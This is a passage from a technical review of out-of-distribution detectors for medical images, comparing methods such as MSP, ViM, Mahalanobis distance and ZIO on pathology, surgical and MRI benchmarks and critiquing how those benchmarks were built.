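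A detector that scores patches must combine their scores into one score for the slide. Averaging works badly when the unfamiliar area is small. Suppose that ordinary patches have a mean score of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that 50 of a slide's 10,000 patches show unfamiliar tissue and have a mean score of 3. Those 50 patches raise the slide's mean by only 0.015. If staining shifts each slide's mean up or down by about 0.1, averaging gives an AUROC of 0.54.

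Averaging only the 50 highest patch scores works much better here. The average rises from about 2.9 to 3.5, which separates the two kinds of slide almost perfectly. But a tissue fold that covers 50 patches could raise it just as much, so a hospital may want to screen for artifacts first. *DiffusionQC* (2026) does this with a diffusion model that treats artifacts as outliers.

Another approach weights patches by their importance to the classifier. In attention-based multiple instance learning, a network gives patch $p$ a weight $a_p$ and combines the patch features into one vector for the slide, $h = \sum_p a_p h_p$. A detector can then score $h$ like the features of any other image. However, the network learns its weights for diagnosis, so it may give an unfamiliar patch almost no weight. *Using Variational Autoencoders for Out of Distribution Detection* uses an autoencoder's representation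 of each patch for both detection and diagnosis, so it doesn't rely on the slide vector alone. *StaDis* (Zhang, Ge and colleagues, 2025) instead applies perturbations and scores each slide by how stable the result remains.

Researchers disagree about whether a small area of unfamiliar tissue should count as out-of-distribution (OOD). Prostate biopsies sometimes include bowel tissue because the organs are adjacent, and Linmans, Elfwing and colleagues (2023) treated such biopsies as OOD. In *Are We Ready for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Digital Pathology?* (2024), Oh, Falahkheirkhah and Bhargava object that the bowel tissue need not change the prostate diagnosis. They would flag the biopsy only if the classifier misreads it or if the bowel tissue could change the patient's treatment.

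### Lymphoma and multi-head networks

Histology researchers first focused on uncertainty. In *Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection in Digital Pathology Using Multi-Head Convolutional Neural Networks*, Linmans, van der Laak and Litjens (2020) trained networks to distinguish normal lymph node tissue from breast cancer that had spread there. The OOD images showed lymph nodes with lymphoma, a cancer of the lymphatic system.

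Their network has one shared body and ten output heads that make separate predictions. The entropy of these predictions is the OOD score. Unlike an ensemble, the network needs only one pass per image. A special training loss distributes corrections unevenly among the heads so that each specialises. Without it, heads that share nearly all their features could easily make the same predictions on every image, including images of lymphoma.

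| Detector | AUROC (interval) | FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.842 (0.775–0.913) | 45% |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.868 (0.799–0.929) | 43% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.883 (0.815–0.941) | 48% |
| Ten heads | 0.917 (0.863–0.965) | 29% |

The ten-head network did best on both measures, but Linmans and colleagues report widely overlapping intervals. Monte Carlo dropout had a better AUROC than the ensemble but a worse FPR@95, so the ranking of the other methods depends on the metric. The comparison covers only one unfamiliar disease and no feature-based detector.

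### Reconstruction and its rivals

In *Diffusion models for out-of-distribution detection in digital pathology* (2024), Linmans, Raya and colleagues tested detectors that need no labels. They applied AnoDDPM, a diffusion model, to the complete test set of Camelyon16, a public collection of lymph node slides. On two tasks that scored individual patches, its AUROCs were 0.941 and 0.869, higher than those of the other unsupervised methods. It replaced anomalous tissue with more benign-looking tissue, as a reconstruction-based detector should. Fully supervised networks did considerably better, which matters if a laboratory already has labelled examples of the anomaly it most wants to catch.

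Pixel errors are a crude measure of unusual tissue, though. *Quantitative benchmarking of anomaly detection methods in digital pathology images* notes that they are too sensitive to edges and background. The main alternative uses a pathology foundation model, a large network trained on a huge collection of tissue images for general use. A detector can measure distances between the model's features without reconstructing the image.

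Pocevičiūtė, Ding and colleagues (2025) asked in the subtitle of a paper in *Computers in Biology and Medicine* whether foundation models "bring the end to reconstruction-based approaches". According to *Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pathology Whole-Slide Images*, they found that existing detectors generalise poorly to data from outside cohorts. That paper also groups their study with work on fairly easy shifts, such as prostate cancer against healthy colon. A poor result on outside data would therefore carry more weight than a good result on such a shift.

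*PatchLens* combines the two approaches. It computes features with the foundation model UNI2-h, then trains decoders to reconstruct those features instead of the pixels. It trained on gastrointestinal slides from one hospital, with an added step to suppress information that identifies the individual slide.

*AI-based anomaly detection for clinical-grade histopathological diagnostics* reports the largest test of anomaly detection, using 17 million images of stomach and colon biopsies from 5,423 cases. The ten most common findings made up about 90% of cases, and the rest included 56 diseases, many of them cancers. This mix is more realistic than a curated dataset with one disease added. The best model detected the 56 diseases without training on them, with AUROCs of 0.95 in the stomach and 0.91 in the colon.

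### Two tests for the same detectors

Oh and colleagues compared the standard detectors under stricter rules because they considered earlier tests too easy, including one by Cao and colleagues that used tissue stained with other dyes. They used two public collections of H&E images: BreakHis, with eight types of breast tumour, and NCT-CRC, with nine types of colon tissue. Each training run left out some types, which the detector then had to distinguish from the types it had been trained on. One run left out muscle but kept connective tissue, which has a similar fibrous structure.

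The other test used covariate shift. The researchers corrupted ID test images with blur, colour changes, scanning faults and artifacts. The detector had to separate the images that the classifier got wrong from those it got right, but did not have to flag every corrupted image.

They scored this second test with the prediction rejection ratio (PRR). Imagine a pathologist who re-reads the images in order of their scores, most suspicious first, and corrects every error. Plotting the remaining error rate against the share of images re-read gives a curve, and $A$ is the area under it:

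$$\text{PRR} = \frac{A_{\text{random}} - A_{\text{detector}}}{A_{\text{random}} - A_{\text{ideal}}}.$$

If the classifier misclassifies 40 of 100 images, a random order gives an area of 0.20. The ideal order, with all 40 errors first, gives 0.08. A detector with an area of 0.14 has a PRR of 0.5, and a random one has a PRR of 0.

Oh and colleagues prefer PRR to AUROC because they consider AUROC sensitive to the classifier's accuracy. But the two measure the same thing on different scales. With an error rate of $e$, the numerator equals $e(1-e)(\text{AUROC}-\tfrac12)$ and the denominator equals $e(1-e)/2$, so

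$$\text{PRR} = 2\,\text{AUROC} - 1,$$

where AUROC compares misread images with correctly read ones. A PRR of 0.5 is an AUROC of 0.75. The real improvement is in the choice of images to compare.

The table shows six detectors on ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network.

| Detector | New breast tumours (AUROC) | New colon tissue (AUROC) | Misread breast images (PRR) | Misread colon images (PRR) |
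|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.784 | 0.862 | 0.458 | 0.635 |
| Generalised entropy | 0.826 | 0.884 | 0.410 | 0.566 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.746 | 0.927 | 0.316 | 0.510 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.836 | 0.928 | 0.268 | 0.379 |
| ViM | 0.851 | 0.928 | 0.299 | 0.409 |
| Ensemble of four | 0.828 | 0.894 | 0.478 | 0.622 |

The detectors' ranking nearly reverses between the two tests, probably because blur moves every image away from the training images, whether or not it changes the classifier's answer. Distance in feature space is then a poor guide to which answers are wrong, while a low top probability indicates an image close to the boundary between classes. Oh and colleagues similarly conclude that detecting unfamiliar tissue calls for the rich information in the features, while detecting errors calls for a score near the final output.

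They also warn that the ranking is unstable. Nearest neighbours tied for first on colon tissue in this table and came last on breast tumours. Across all their networks, they recommend ViM first for detecting unfamiliar tissue, followed by nearest neighbours and the Mahalanobis distance. For detecting misclassified images, they recommend MSP or an ensemble.

The breast results are harder to interpret because the researchers describe dividing BreakHis by sample and do not mention keeping each patient's images together. If images of one tumour ended up in both the training set and the test set, test images of the known tumour types would look unusually similar to the training images. The held-out types come from other tumours, so a detector could succeed partly by recognising new patients rather than new tumour types.

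### Ensembles, pretraining and architecture

An ensemble gives two uncertainty scores. Total uncertainty is the entropy of the averaged probabilities. Epistemic uncertainty is total uncertainty minus the average entropy of the individual networks, so it measures only their disagreement. If two networks both assign 50% to each of two diseases, total uncertainty is 0.69 and epistemic uncertainty is 0. If each network assigns 100% to a different disease, both scores are 0.69.

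Epistemic uncertainty often did worse than total uncertainty at OOD detection, although in theory it should do better because it should stay low for images that are merely ambiguous. With a ResNet-50 pretrained on everyday photographs, total uncertainty scored 0.875 on unfamiliar colon tissue and epistemic uncertainty scored 0.763. One explanation is that networks with similar training make the same confident mistakes about unfamiliar tissue. Oh and colleagues conclude that one network, using ViM to detect new tissue and MSP to detect errors, can match an ensemble of four with much less computation. The ensembles did classify more accurately, so they may still be worthwhile.

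Pretraining made a larger difference than the choice of detector. The next table shows ViM's results with several sets of starting weights for ResNet-50 and for a vision transformer (ViT), a network that processes an image as a sequence of small squares.

| Network and pretraining | Accuracy, breast | AUROC, breast | Accuracy, colon | AUROC, colon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, none | 73.3% | 0.623 | 78.9% | 0.649 |
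| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 43.8% | 0.486 | 93.8% | 0.844 |
| ResNet-50, tissue patches (SwAV) | 96.6% | 0.864 | 95.8% | 0.886 |
| ViT, none | 43.3% | 0.605 | 76.9% | 0.700 |
| ViT, ImageNet | 95.1% | 0.790 | 97.2% | 0.872 |
| ViT, BiomedCLIP | 95.5% | 0.808 | 96.5% | 0.834 |
| ViT, QuiltNet | 60.2% | 0.661 | 95.0% | 0.823 |

SwAV is a method for training a model on unlabelled images, in this case 19 million H&E patches from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA). BiomedCLIP was trained on captioned biomedical images, without H&E slides. QuiltNet was trained on a million captioned H&E images but did worse than BiomedCLIP in every column.

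The ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet barely learned its classification task on breast tumours, so its results are weak evidence that ImageNet pretraining is harmful. The transformer pretrained on the same images reached 95.1% accuracy, so the problem is probably how the ResNet-50 weights responded to the training settings. Oh and colleagues recommend pathology pretraining as the safer choice, and ImageNet only when pathology weights are unavailable.

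Pathology pretraining can be done with little computing power. The researchers also trained networks on about 272,000 labelled patches covering 32 cancer types, which took a few hours on a single graphics card. A ResNet-50 pretrained this way scored 0.833 on new breast tumours with ViM, compared with 0.819 after pretraining with one of the methods that used 19 million patches.

This shared preparation allowed a fair comparison of architectures. ConvNeXt beat both transformers, ViT and Swin, on more measures than it lost, although Swin scored highest on new breast tumours, at 0.871. On colon tissue, ViM scored between 0.920 and 0.928 with those three networks but only 0.827 with ResNet-50. The age of the design seems to matter more than whether it uses convolutions, which is a concern because the field still relies heavily on ResNets.

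### Comparing slides with words

The 2026 detector, ZIO, needs no classifier and no training of its own. It uses a foundation model trained to place tissue images and matching text close together in one feature space. The familiar classes in its main test are the two most common types of lung cancer, adenocarcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma.

For each class $c$, ZIO first averages the features of phrases such as "the pathology image shows lung adenocarcinoma", using several synonyms, to get a text prototype $w_c^{\text{text}}$. It takes an image prototype $w_c^{\text{image}}$ from one example slide. It then averages the two prototypes and compares the result with the features $z$ of a new slide:

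$$w_c = \operatorname{norm}\!\big(\tfrac12 w_c^{\text{image}} + \tfrac12 w_c^{\text{text}}\big), \qquad s_{\text{ZIO}}(x) = -\max_c z^{\top} w_c .$$

Here $\operatorname{norm}$ scales a vector to length one. A slide that resembles neither lung cancer gets a high score.

One version of ZIO uses TITAN, a foundation model that produces a single feature vector for the whole slide. The other uses CONCH, which produces one per patch. For CONCH, ZIO finds the ten patches most similar to each class and averages those ten similarities. Its developers tried between one and 100 patches, and ten worked best in their test.

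This rule depends on the most familiar patches, so a slide with 50 unfamiliar patches would pass if ten others closely resembled a known lung cancer. ZIO can therefore find a small familiar tumour in a large slide, but it may miss a small lymphoma beside that tumour.

The developers compared ZIO with 40 other detectors on more than 14,700 slides. In the table, the AUROC with TITAN comes before each slash and the AUROC with CONCH comes after it.

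| Detector | Brain cancer | Pancreatic cancer | Breast cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.775 / 0.697 | 0.809 / 0.644 | 0.781 / 0.612 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.784 / 0.588 | 0.809 / 0.493 | 0.792 / 0.594 |
| ViM | 0.864 / 0.832 | 0.874 / 0.721 | 0.855 / 0.788 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.949 / 0.738 | 0.911 / 0.618 | 0.936 / 0.713 |
| Text prototypes only | 0.973 / 0.997 | 0.910 / 0.954 | 0.912 / 0.880 |
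| Image prototypes only | 0.968 / 0.939 | 0.940 / 0.894 | 0.929 / 0.767 |
| ZIO | 0.989 / 0.994 | 0.966 / 0.965 | 0.955 / 0.901 |

Every detector started from the same TITAN or CONCH features, but the comparison still favours ZIO. The other detectors needed a classifier, so ZIO's developers trained a ResNet-18 on the features and ran the detectors on that. They chose ResNet-18 because many detectors need the inner layers of such a network, but it is designed for images, and here its input was a single row of numbers whose order has no spatial meaning. Training it to separate two lung cancers may well have removed information about other cancers. Image prototypes, which use one slide per class and don't need the ResNet-18, beat the Mahalanobis distance on two of the three cancers with TITAN. Computing the Mahalanobis distance directly on TITAN's features would be a fairer comparison.

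With CONCH, the other detectors also depended on attention weights learned for the lung diagnosis, which may explain why most of them did so much worse.

The other detectors had more difficulty with other lung diseases. On two sets of non-cancerous lung conditions, ZIO scored 0.976 and 0.973, while the Mahalanobis distance scored 0.723 and 0.744. The gap was smaller on rare lung cancers, where ZIO scored 0.870 and the Mahalanobis distance scored 0.797.

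The next test used seven rare brain tumours as the familiar classes and 118 other types as OOD. ZIO scored 0.926 with TITAN and 0.749 with CONCH. At a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar slides, the TITAN version accepted 28% of unfamiliar ones and the CONCH version accepted 71%. The developers suggest that single patches lack the wider context needed to tell such similar tumours apart.

Detectors that rely on text alone can fail badly. When slides with immunohistochemical stains were the familiar class, TITAN's text prototypes scored 0.147 against H&E slides of brain tumours, ranking the H&E slides as more familiar than the immunohistochemical ones. On the same slides, image prototypes scored above 0.999 and ZIO scored 0.996.

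### What the pretrained model has already seen

A lung cancer classifier has not been trained on breast cancer, but the foundation models TITAN and CONCH probably have. *Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pathology Whole-Slide Images* does not discuss whether their pretraining data included the test cancers, or even the test slides. Overlap in tissue type is not necessarily unfair, because a hospital using the same foundation model would get the same benefit, but the results may not extend to diseases missing from the model's pretraining data. Overlap in slides would be a more serious problem. *Benchmarking foundation models as feature extractors for weakly supervised computational pathology* raises a related concern about data leakage when researchers test such models on images from the institutions that supplied the training data.

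The same question applies to Oh and colleagues' pathology pretraining. TCGA includes breast and colon cancers, so their networks had probably seen tissue much like the held-out types, though without the test labels. ImageNet's everyday photographs contain no such tissue, yet the transformer pretrained on them still scored 0.872 on new colon tissue with ViM, which shows that a detector can do well without earlier exposure.

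The features of foundation models also encode which hospital a slide came from. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) found that only one of ten models had features that reflected biology more than the medical centre, and only slightly. *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (2026) found weaknesses of this kind in all 20 models it tested. In the soft tissue study, TITAN's slide features varied less with the scanner than those of patch models did.

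A detector built on such features could flag a slide because of its source. ZIO's main test partly rules this out, since its lung slides and some of its OOD slides come from the same American consortium, CPTAC. Breast cancer slides scored 0.951 when they came from CPTAC, and 0.957 and 0.955 when they came from two outside collections, so changing the source barely raised the score. The tests on other lung diseases lack this control, because their in-distribution and OOD slides came from different collections.

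False alarms are harder to judge because all the slides of the two familiar lung cancers in the main test came from CPTAC. The results therefore do not show how often ZIO would reject the same cancers from another laboratory. The developers' data include 623 slides of both cancers from a separate screening trial, which would be enough to measure this.

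## How does the ranking change with the kind of shift?

The ranking can reverse when the kind of shift changes, even if the classifier and its training images stay the same. In OpenMIBOOD, ODIN comes 15th of 24 detectors overall but second on the far-OOD images of the surgical benchmark. ViM comes second overall but does only slightly better than chance on those images. Feature-based detectors lead on average, and much of their lead seems to come from differences in scanner, stain and colour. When only the disease changes, most of them do about as well as the classifier's own confidence.

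### Three classifiers and 24 detectors

Gutbrod and colleagues built OpenMIBOOD from 14 datasets and trained one classifier for each of its three benchmarks. The histology classifier, a ResNet50, sorts small crops of human breast tumour into dividing cells, lookalikes and other tissue. The surgical classifier, a ResNet18, labels each frame of gallbladder surgery with one of six instruments or "no instrument". The brain classifier, a 3D network designed for video, recognises Alzheimer's disease on MRI. The classifiers' F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, were 0.82, 0.80 and 0.74 respectively.

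All the detectors are post-hoc, so within a benchmark they share the same trained network. Six are feature-based, nine are confidence-based and nine are hybrids. Gutbrod and colleagues rank them by AUROC on near-OOD images, averaged over the three benchmarks, because they consider errors on such images the most likely to lead to a misdiagnosis. The ID test sets contain only 251 crops from five slides, 427 frames from one operation, and 181 brain scans, so AUROC differences of one or two hundredths between detectors mean little.

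The table gives results from the paper's October 2025 revision. Each cell lists the AUROC for covariate shift, near-OOD images and far-OOD images, in that order.

| Detector | Histology | Surgery | Brain MRI | Near-OOD average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, multi-layer | 0.992 / 0.918 / 1.000 | 0.651 / 0.971 / 0.985 | 1.000 / 0.995 / 1.000 | 0.961 |
| ViM | 0.597 / 0.627 / 0.848 | 0.724 / 0.811 / 0.553 | 0.988 / 0.984 / 1.000 | 0.807 |
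| Residual score | 0.603 / 0.658 / 0.924 | 0.571 / 0.770 / 0.573 | 0.970 / 0.967 / 1.000 | 0.798 |
| Mahalanobis, last layer | 0.586 / 0.632 / 0.909 | 0.560 / 0.765 / 0.515 | 0.963 / 0.962 / 1.000 | 0.786 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.580 / 0.616 / 0.902 | 0.341 / 0.554 / 0.378 | 0.988 / 0.977 / 1.000 | 0.716 |
| ODIN | 0.564 / 0.614 / 0.851 | 0.343 / 0.418 / 0.718 | 0.535 / 0.595 / 0.586 | 0.542 |
| MSP | 0.534 / 0.559 / 0.809 | 0.320 / 0.502 / 0.325 | 0.370 / 0.535 / 0.785 | 0.532 |
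| Energy | 0.545 / 0.569 / 0.845 | 0.320 / 0.402 / 0.343 | 0.339 / 0.494 / 0.697 | 0.488 |

On near-OOD images, feature-based detectors averaged 0.661 in histology, 0.707 in surgery and 0.921 in brain MRI. Confidence-based detectors averaged 0.558, 0.495 and 0.521, which is close to chance, and the hybrids fell in between. Part of the gap is due to the multi-layer Mahalanobis detector, which learned its layer weights using OOD validation images. Without this detector, the feature-based averages drop to 0.609, 0.654 and 0.906.

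On histology, every detector in the table detects far-OOD images better than near-OOD ones, as the names suggest. In surgery, however, ViM falls from 0.811 on near-OOD images to 0.553 on far-OOD ones, and the residual score and the last-layer Mahalanobis distance fall by similar amounts. A detector's performance on far-OOD images can also differ widely between benchmarks. Nearest neighbours scores 0.902 on cell samples in other stains but 0.378 on bowel polyps and cataract surgery, where it tends to score the OOD images as more in-distribution than the ID ones.

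### New tumours, with and without a new scanner

The histology benchmark lets readers separate a change of disease from a change of equipment. Its near-OOD images come from seven sets of slides, called domains. According to Gutbrod and colleagues, the images in domains 5 and 7 come from the same institute as the ID images, with the same scanner and staining protocol, so only the tumour type is new. The other five domains have both a new tumour type and a different scanner or staining.

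The next table averages the published AUROCs over each group of domains. The last column covers the same breast cancer on other scanners.

| Detector | New tumour only | New tumour and new scanner or stain | New scanner only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, multi-layer | 0.726 | 0.995 | 0.992 |
| Residual score | 0.597 | 0.682 | 0.603 |
| Mahalanobis, last layer | 0.581 | 0.653 | 0.586 |
| Energy | 0.579 | 0.564 | 0.545 |
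| Nearest neighbours | 0.569 | 0.635 | 0.580 |
| MSP | 0.569 | 0.555 | 0.534 |
| ViM | 0.563 | 0.652 | 0.597 |
| ODIN | 0.562 | 0.634 | 0.564 |

When only the tumour changes, the last-layer Mahalanobis distance performs about as well as the energy score, and nearest neighbours about as well as MSP. The two feature-based detectors, Mahalanobis and nearest neighbours, do better than the others when the scanner or stain changes as well. Most of their advantage on "unfamiliar diseases" in this benchmark therefore comes from differences in scanner or stain.

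The multi-layer Mahalanobis detector shows the effect most clearly. Gutbrod and colleagues compare domain 5, a different human tumour from the same laboratory, with domain 6a, a tumour from another species on another scanner. The AUROC was 0.990 on domain 6a and 0.715 on domain 5. To catch 95% of the domain 6a crops, the detector would also flag 2% of ID crops. For domain 5 it would flag 84%. (The paper defines FPR@95 with the threshold set on ID images, but its histology values are all multiples of 1/251, which fits only the share of the 251 ID crops flagged.)

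Gutbrod and colleagues attribute the difference to the early layers, which respond to edges, shapes and colours. The detector also averages each feature over all positions in the image, which probably adds to the effect. If a new stain raises a colour feature by 0.2 at every position, the average also rises by 0.2. If an unfamiliar cell raises a shape feature by 1 but fills only a tenth of the crop, the average rises by 0.1. If both averages have a standard deviation of 0.05 across ID crops, the stain shifts its average by four standard deviations and the cell by only two.

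Even so, the multi-layer detector has the best score on the new tumours alone, at 0.726. Its early layers may detect features of the tumours themselves, but it also had an advantage because it was tuned on other slides from the same domains.

### When the classifier is more confident on unfamiliar images

In the surgical benchmark, confidence-based detectors often score well below 0.5, which cannot happen by chance across so many images. It means the classifier was more confident on the OOD images than on the ID ones.

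The clearest case is the video of robotic surgery on pigs, where the classifier predicts "grasper" with more confidence than on ID frames. Gutbrod and colleagues suggest that it tends to predict "grasper" for any instrument that doesn't clearly belong to another class. A detector that takes high confidence as a sign that an image is ID therefore ranks the robotic instruments as more likely to be ID than the real graspers. The nine confidence-based detectors averaged 0.337 on this dataset, and the energy score was only 0.144.

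Reversing the sign of the energy score would raise its result from 0.144 to 0.856, but would lower its result on another near-OOD set, gallbladder operations with different instruments, from 0.608 to 0.392. A hospital could not know in advance which sign to use.

The last-layer Mahalanobis distance reached 0.948 on the pig frames, and the residual score reached 0.955. Both detectors give a large weight to directions in feature space along which ID features hardly vary, so the frames must differ from the grasper class in those directions, even though they lie near it on a t-SNE map. Nearest neighbours, which treats all directions equally, scored 0.409.

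MSP fails on the bowel polyp images for a different reason. It scored 0.285 because the classifier tends to answer "no instrument" with more confidence on them than on ID frames. That answer is usually right, since only 10 of the 1,000 polyp images contain an instrument. Far-OOD images do not necessarily make a classifier uncertain, because it may still be able to answer its question easily on images from another procedure.

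ODIN ranked second on the surgical far-OOD images because it scored 0.835 on the polyps. On cataract surgery, the other far-OOD set, it ranked only fifth with 0.601, and on the pig frames it scored 0.186. ODIN starts from the same logits as MSP, so its gain on polyps must come from temperature scaling and the small changes to the pixels. Gutbrod and colleagues do not explain why these help on polyps and hurt on pigs.

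*Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs* (2024) likewise concludes that confidence-based detectors perform worse than feature-based ones partly because they rely on the false assumption that OOD artefacts always lower a model's confidence.

Smoke produced the lowest scores. On frames with medium smoke, where the instrument is still clearly visible, MSP scored 0.238, nearest neighbours 0.240 and even the multi-layer Mahalanobis detector 0.457. Gutbrod and colleagues point out that the smoke often lies away from the instrument, in parts of the image the classifier makes little use of. They expect smoke to have a larger effect on the features of a classifier trained to recognise organs.

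That could explain a score near 0.5, but not one of 0.24. A more likely explanation is how the videos were split. The ID test frames all come from one operation that the classifier never saw in training. The smoky test frames come from five operations, four of which also supplied its training frames. The smoky frames may therefore look more familiar simply because the classifier was trained on the same patients, cameras and lighting. If so, the low scores are weak evidence about whether these detectors can recognise smoke.

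ViM scored 0.636 on medium smoke, compared with 0.391 for the residual score. The paper's discussion gives the opposite order and attributes ViM's lower score to the energy score, so this comparison needs some caution.

### Brain scans and the source of the image

Feature-based detectors came closest to perfect scores on brain MRI. The last-layer Mahalanobis distance scored 0.947 on strokes, 0.938 on tumours and 1.000 on CT scans from the same collection as the MRI. This detector seems to identify unfamiliar brain disease reliably.

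However, it also scored 0.926 on ordinary scans from a scanner model held out of training. These scans show the same two groups of people, with and without Alzheimer's disease. Nearest neighbours even scored slightly higher on the held-out scanner (0.976) than on the strokes (0.963). The stroke and tumour scans come from other collections, with their own scanners and, for the tumours, their own preprocessing. A detector could therefore reach most of its score without reacting to lesions. Scans of healthy brains from the hospitals that supplied the strokes would show how much the lesions contribute, but the benchmark has none.

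To limit this problem, Gutbrod and colleagues resampled the stroke scans to the same resolution as the ID scans, removed the skull with the same software, left out four groups of poor-quality scans, and dropped scans in which the lesion lay outside the central region that the classifier receives. These steps make the images more alike, but scans from the held-out scanner were prepared in much the same way and the detector still distinguished them from the ID scans.

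The relative Mahalanobis distance did much worse than the ordinary version, scoring 0.580 versus 0.963 on covariate shift and 0.717 versus 0.962 on near-OOD images. The relative version cancels directions in which the classes do not differ. With only two classes, that includes nearly every direction, and a change of scanner probably affects many of them.

Maximum softmax probability (MSP) scored 0.194 on T2-weighted scans, a covariate shift that the last-layer Mahalanobis distance detected perfectly. Having only two classes also distorts the average for confidence-based detectors here, because MSP, its temperature-scaled version and a generalised entropy score then all depend only on the gap between the two logits. Their AUROCs on near-OOD brain scans are identical, so the average counts one ranking three times.

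### Why everyday photographs give a different order

Gutbrod and colleagues compared their results for 24 detectors with OpenOOD's results for the same detectors on ImageNet. Detectors that ranked high on medical near-OOD images tended to rank low on ImageNet's near-OOD images. The top four on the medical images came 23rd, 19th, 24th and 22nd on ImageNet's. Across all 24 detectors, the rank correlation is about −0.47, where −1 would be a complete reversal and 0 no relation.

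| Detector | Medical near-OOD | ImageNet near-OOD | ImageNet against textures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, multi-layer | 0.961 | 0.545 | 0.933 |
| ViM | 0.807 | 0.721 | 0.980 |
| Residual score | 0.798 | 0.484 | 0.878 |
| Mahalanobis, last layer | 0.786 | 0.554 | 0.898 |
| SCALE | 0.597 | 0.814 | 0.976 |
| ASH | 0.576 | 0.796 | 0.979 |
| MSP | 0.532 | 0.760 | 0.824 |
| Energy | 0.488 | 0.764 | 0.885 |

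SCALE, which rescales the features before computing the energy, ranked first on ImageNet and tenth on the medical benchmarks. A developer who chose a detector from the ImageNet ranking would have picked one that performs poorly on all but a few of the medical shifts. Gutbrod and colleagues name ViM as the closest to an all-round method, though 18 detectors scored higher than it on ImageNet's near-OOD images.

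They suggest that medical images favour feature-based detectors because the images vary less. The average standard deviation of pixel intensity is 0.148 in the histology set and 0.149 in the surgical set, compared with 0.226 in ImageNet. Medical classifiers also have few classes. They argue that both facts may lead to more compact feature spaces in which OOD images stand out. They offer this explanation as a starting point for research, but there are several reasons to doubt it in the benchmark's results.

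Pixel intensity is a poor measure of a collection's variety. A thousand copies of one high-contrast X-ray would have a large standard deviation but no variety. The researchers also normalised the pixel values before passing images to the histology and surgical classifiers, which removes the difference they cite.

The histology and surgical sets have almost identical standard deviations, so the explanation also implies that they should favour feature-based detectors over confidence-based ones to the same degree. But the gap is 0.10 in histology and 0.21 in surgery. The number of classes doesn't predict the gap either. The gap is largest for brain MRI, which has two classes, but smaller for histology, with three, than for surgery, with seven.

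The ranking changes even within a single benchmark. ODIN does worse than nearest neighbours on the surgical near-OOD images but far better on the far-OOD ones. The ID images are the same in both comparisons, so their variety cannot explain the change.

The kind of shift seems a better explanation. ImageNet's near-OOD images are photographs of objects from unfamiliar classes, so mostly the content changes. In medicine, near-OOD images also tend to come from another hospital, scanner or species. The last column of the table supports this reading with results for photographs of textures such as fabric and stone, which differ from ImageNet's objects over the whole picture. The multi-layer Mahalanobis detector beats MSP by 0.11 on these textures, even though the ID images are still everyday photographs.

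Medical studies that change only the disease support the same conclusion. Berger and colleagues found that the Mahalanobis distance performed worse than MSP on fractures, and Guha Roy and colleagues found the same on rare skin conditions. If feature-based detectors did better simply because the images were medical, the Mahalanobis distance should have outperformed MSP in both studies.

### Which layer to use

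If early layers carry information about equipment and late layers about the diagnosis, the best layer for a detector should depend on the kind of shift. *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks* tested this by computing the Mahalanobis distance after every step of a network, including each convolution, normalisation and ReLU.

In their first experiments, Anthony and Kamnitsas used a ResNet18 trained to distinguish chest X-rays showing an enlarged heart from those showing a collapsed lung. They pasted grey squares onto the test X-rays, covering 5% to 10% of the image. Larger squares were easier to detect, and early layers detected them best. White rings were easiest to detect at a different depth. When they fitted a weighted combination of layers to one artefact, it did worse on the other.

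They then tested real differences between X-rays. In one test, they trained on X-rays without any support devices and used X-rays with pacemakers as OOD images. They labelled half of the frontal X-rays in CheXpert by hand for this test, because the dataset's own label for support devices was too crude. In the other, they trained only on X-rays of men and used those of women as OOD images. In both tests, the classifier had to recognise pleural effusion.

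| Detector, ResNet18 (AUROC) | Pacemakers | Unseen sex |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.584 | 0.570 |
| ODIN | 0.661 | 0.604 |
| Mahalanobis, last hidden layer | 0.571 | 0.556 |
| Mahalanobis, all layers | 0.645 | 0.643 |
| Mahalanobis, all layers but the last | 0.714 | 0.703 |
| Mahalanobis, best single layer | 0.751 | 0.722 |

The Mahalanobis distance did worse than MSP when measured at the last hidden layer, where most studies measure it. Leaving that layer out of the combination raised the AUROC by 0.06 to 0.07. The researchers suggest that poor results at this layer may have hidden the method's potential. The figures for the best single layer are an upper limit, because finding that layer required the OOD test images.

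The evidence that each shift needs its own layer is weaker in the tests on real shifts than in the tests with squares and rings. In the ResNet18, the best layers for both real shifts were fairly deep, at step 51 for pacemakers and step 44 for unseen sex. In a second network, VGG16, both shifts were easiest to detect in the deepest quarter of the network. There is much stronger evidence against using the last hidden layer than for any particular alternative.

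Anthony and Kamnitsas propose running four detectors at different depths and flagging an image if any of them flags it. With thresholds tuned jointly on pacemakers and unseen sex, this gave a balanced accuracy of 71.4%, compared with 68.1% for the best weighted combination. The 71.4% is again an upper limit, because the thresholds were tuned on the same shifts used for testing. Each of the four detectors can also raise a false alarm, which makes the thresholds harder to set when the kind of shift isn't known in advance.

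Later work on OpenMIBOOD found a similar dependence on the kind of shift. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* fitted the weights of the multi-layer Mahalanobis detector to one OOD dataset at a time. The weights favoured shallow layers for some histology shifts, intermediate layers for some surgical shifts and deeper layers for ImageNet. Even the two near-OOD sets for ImageNet led to different weights.

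The paper's own detector, PRISM, combines two measurements instead of choosing between them. It averages each layer's features over the image, scales each resulting vector to length one, and joins the vectors into one. It then finds the principal subspace of the ID images and multiplies the squared Mahalanobis distance within that subspace by the squared length of what lies outside it. The paper reports that PRISM, with one fixed configuration, has the best mean AUROC across medical, industrial and everyday images. Because the two measurements are multiplied, an image that is extremely unusual on one and almost perfectly ordinary on the other can still get a low score.

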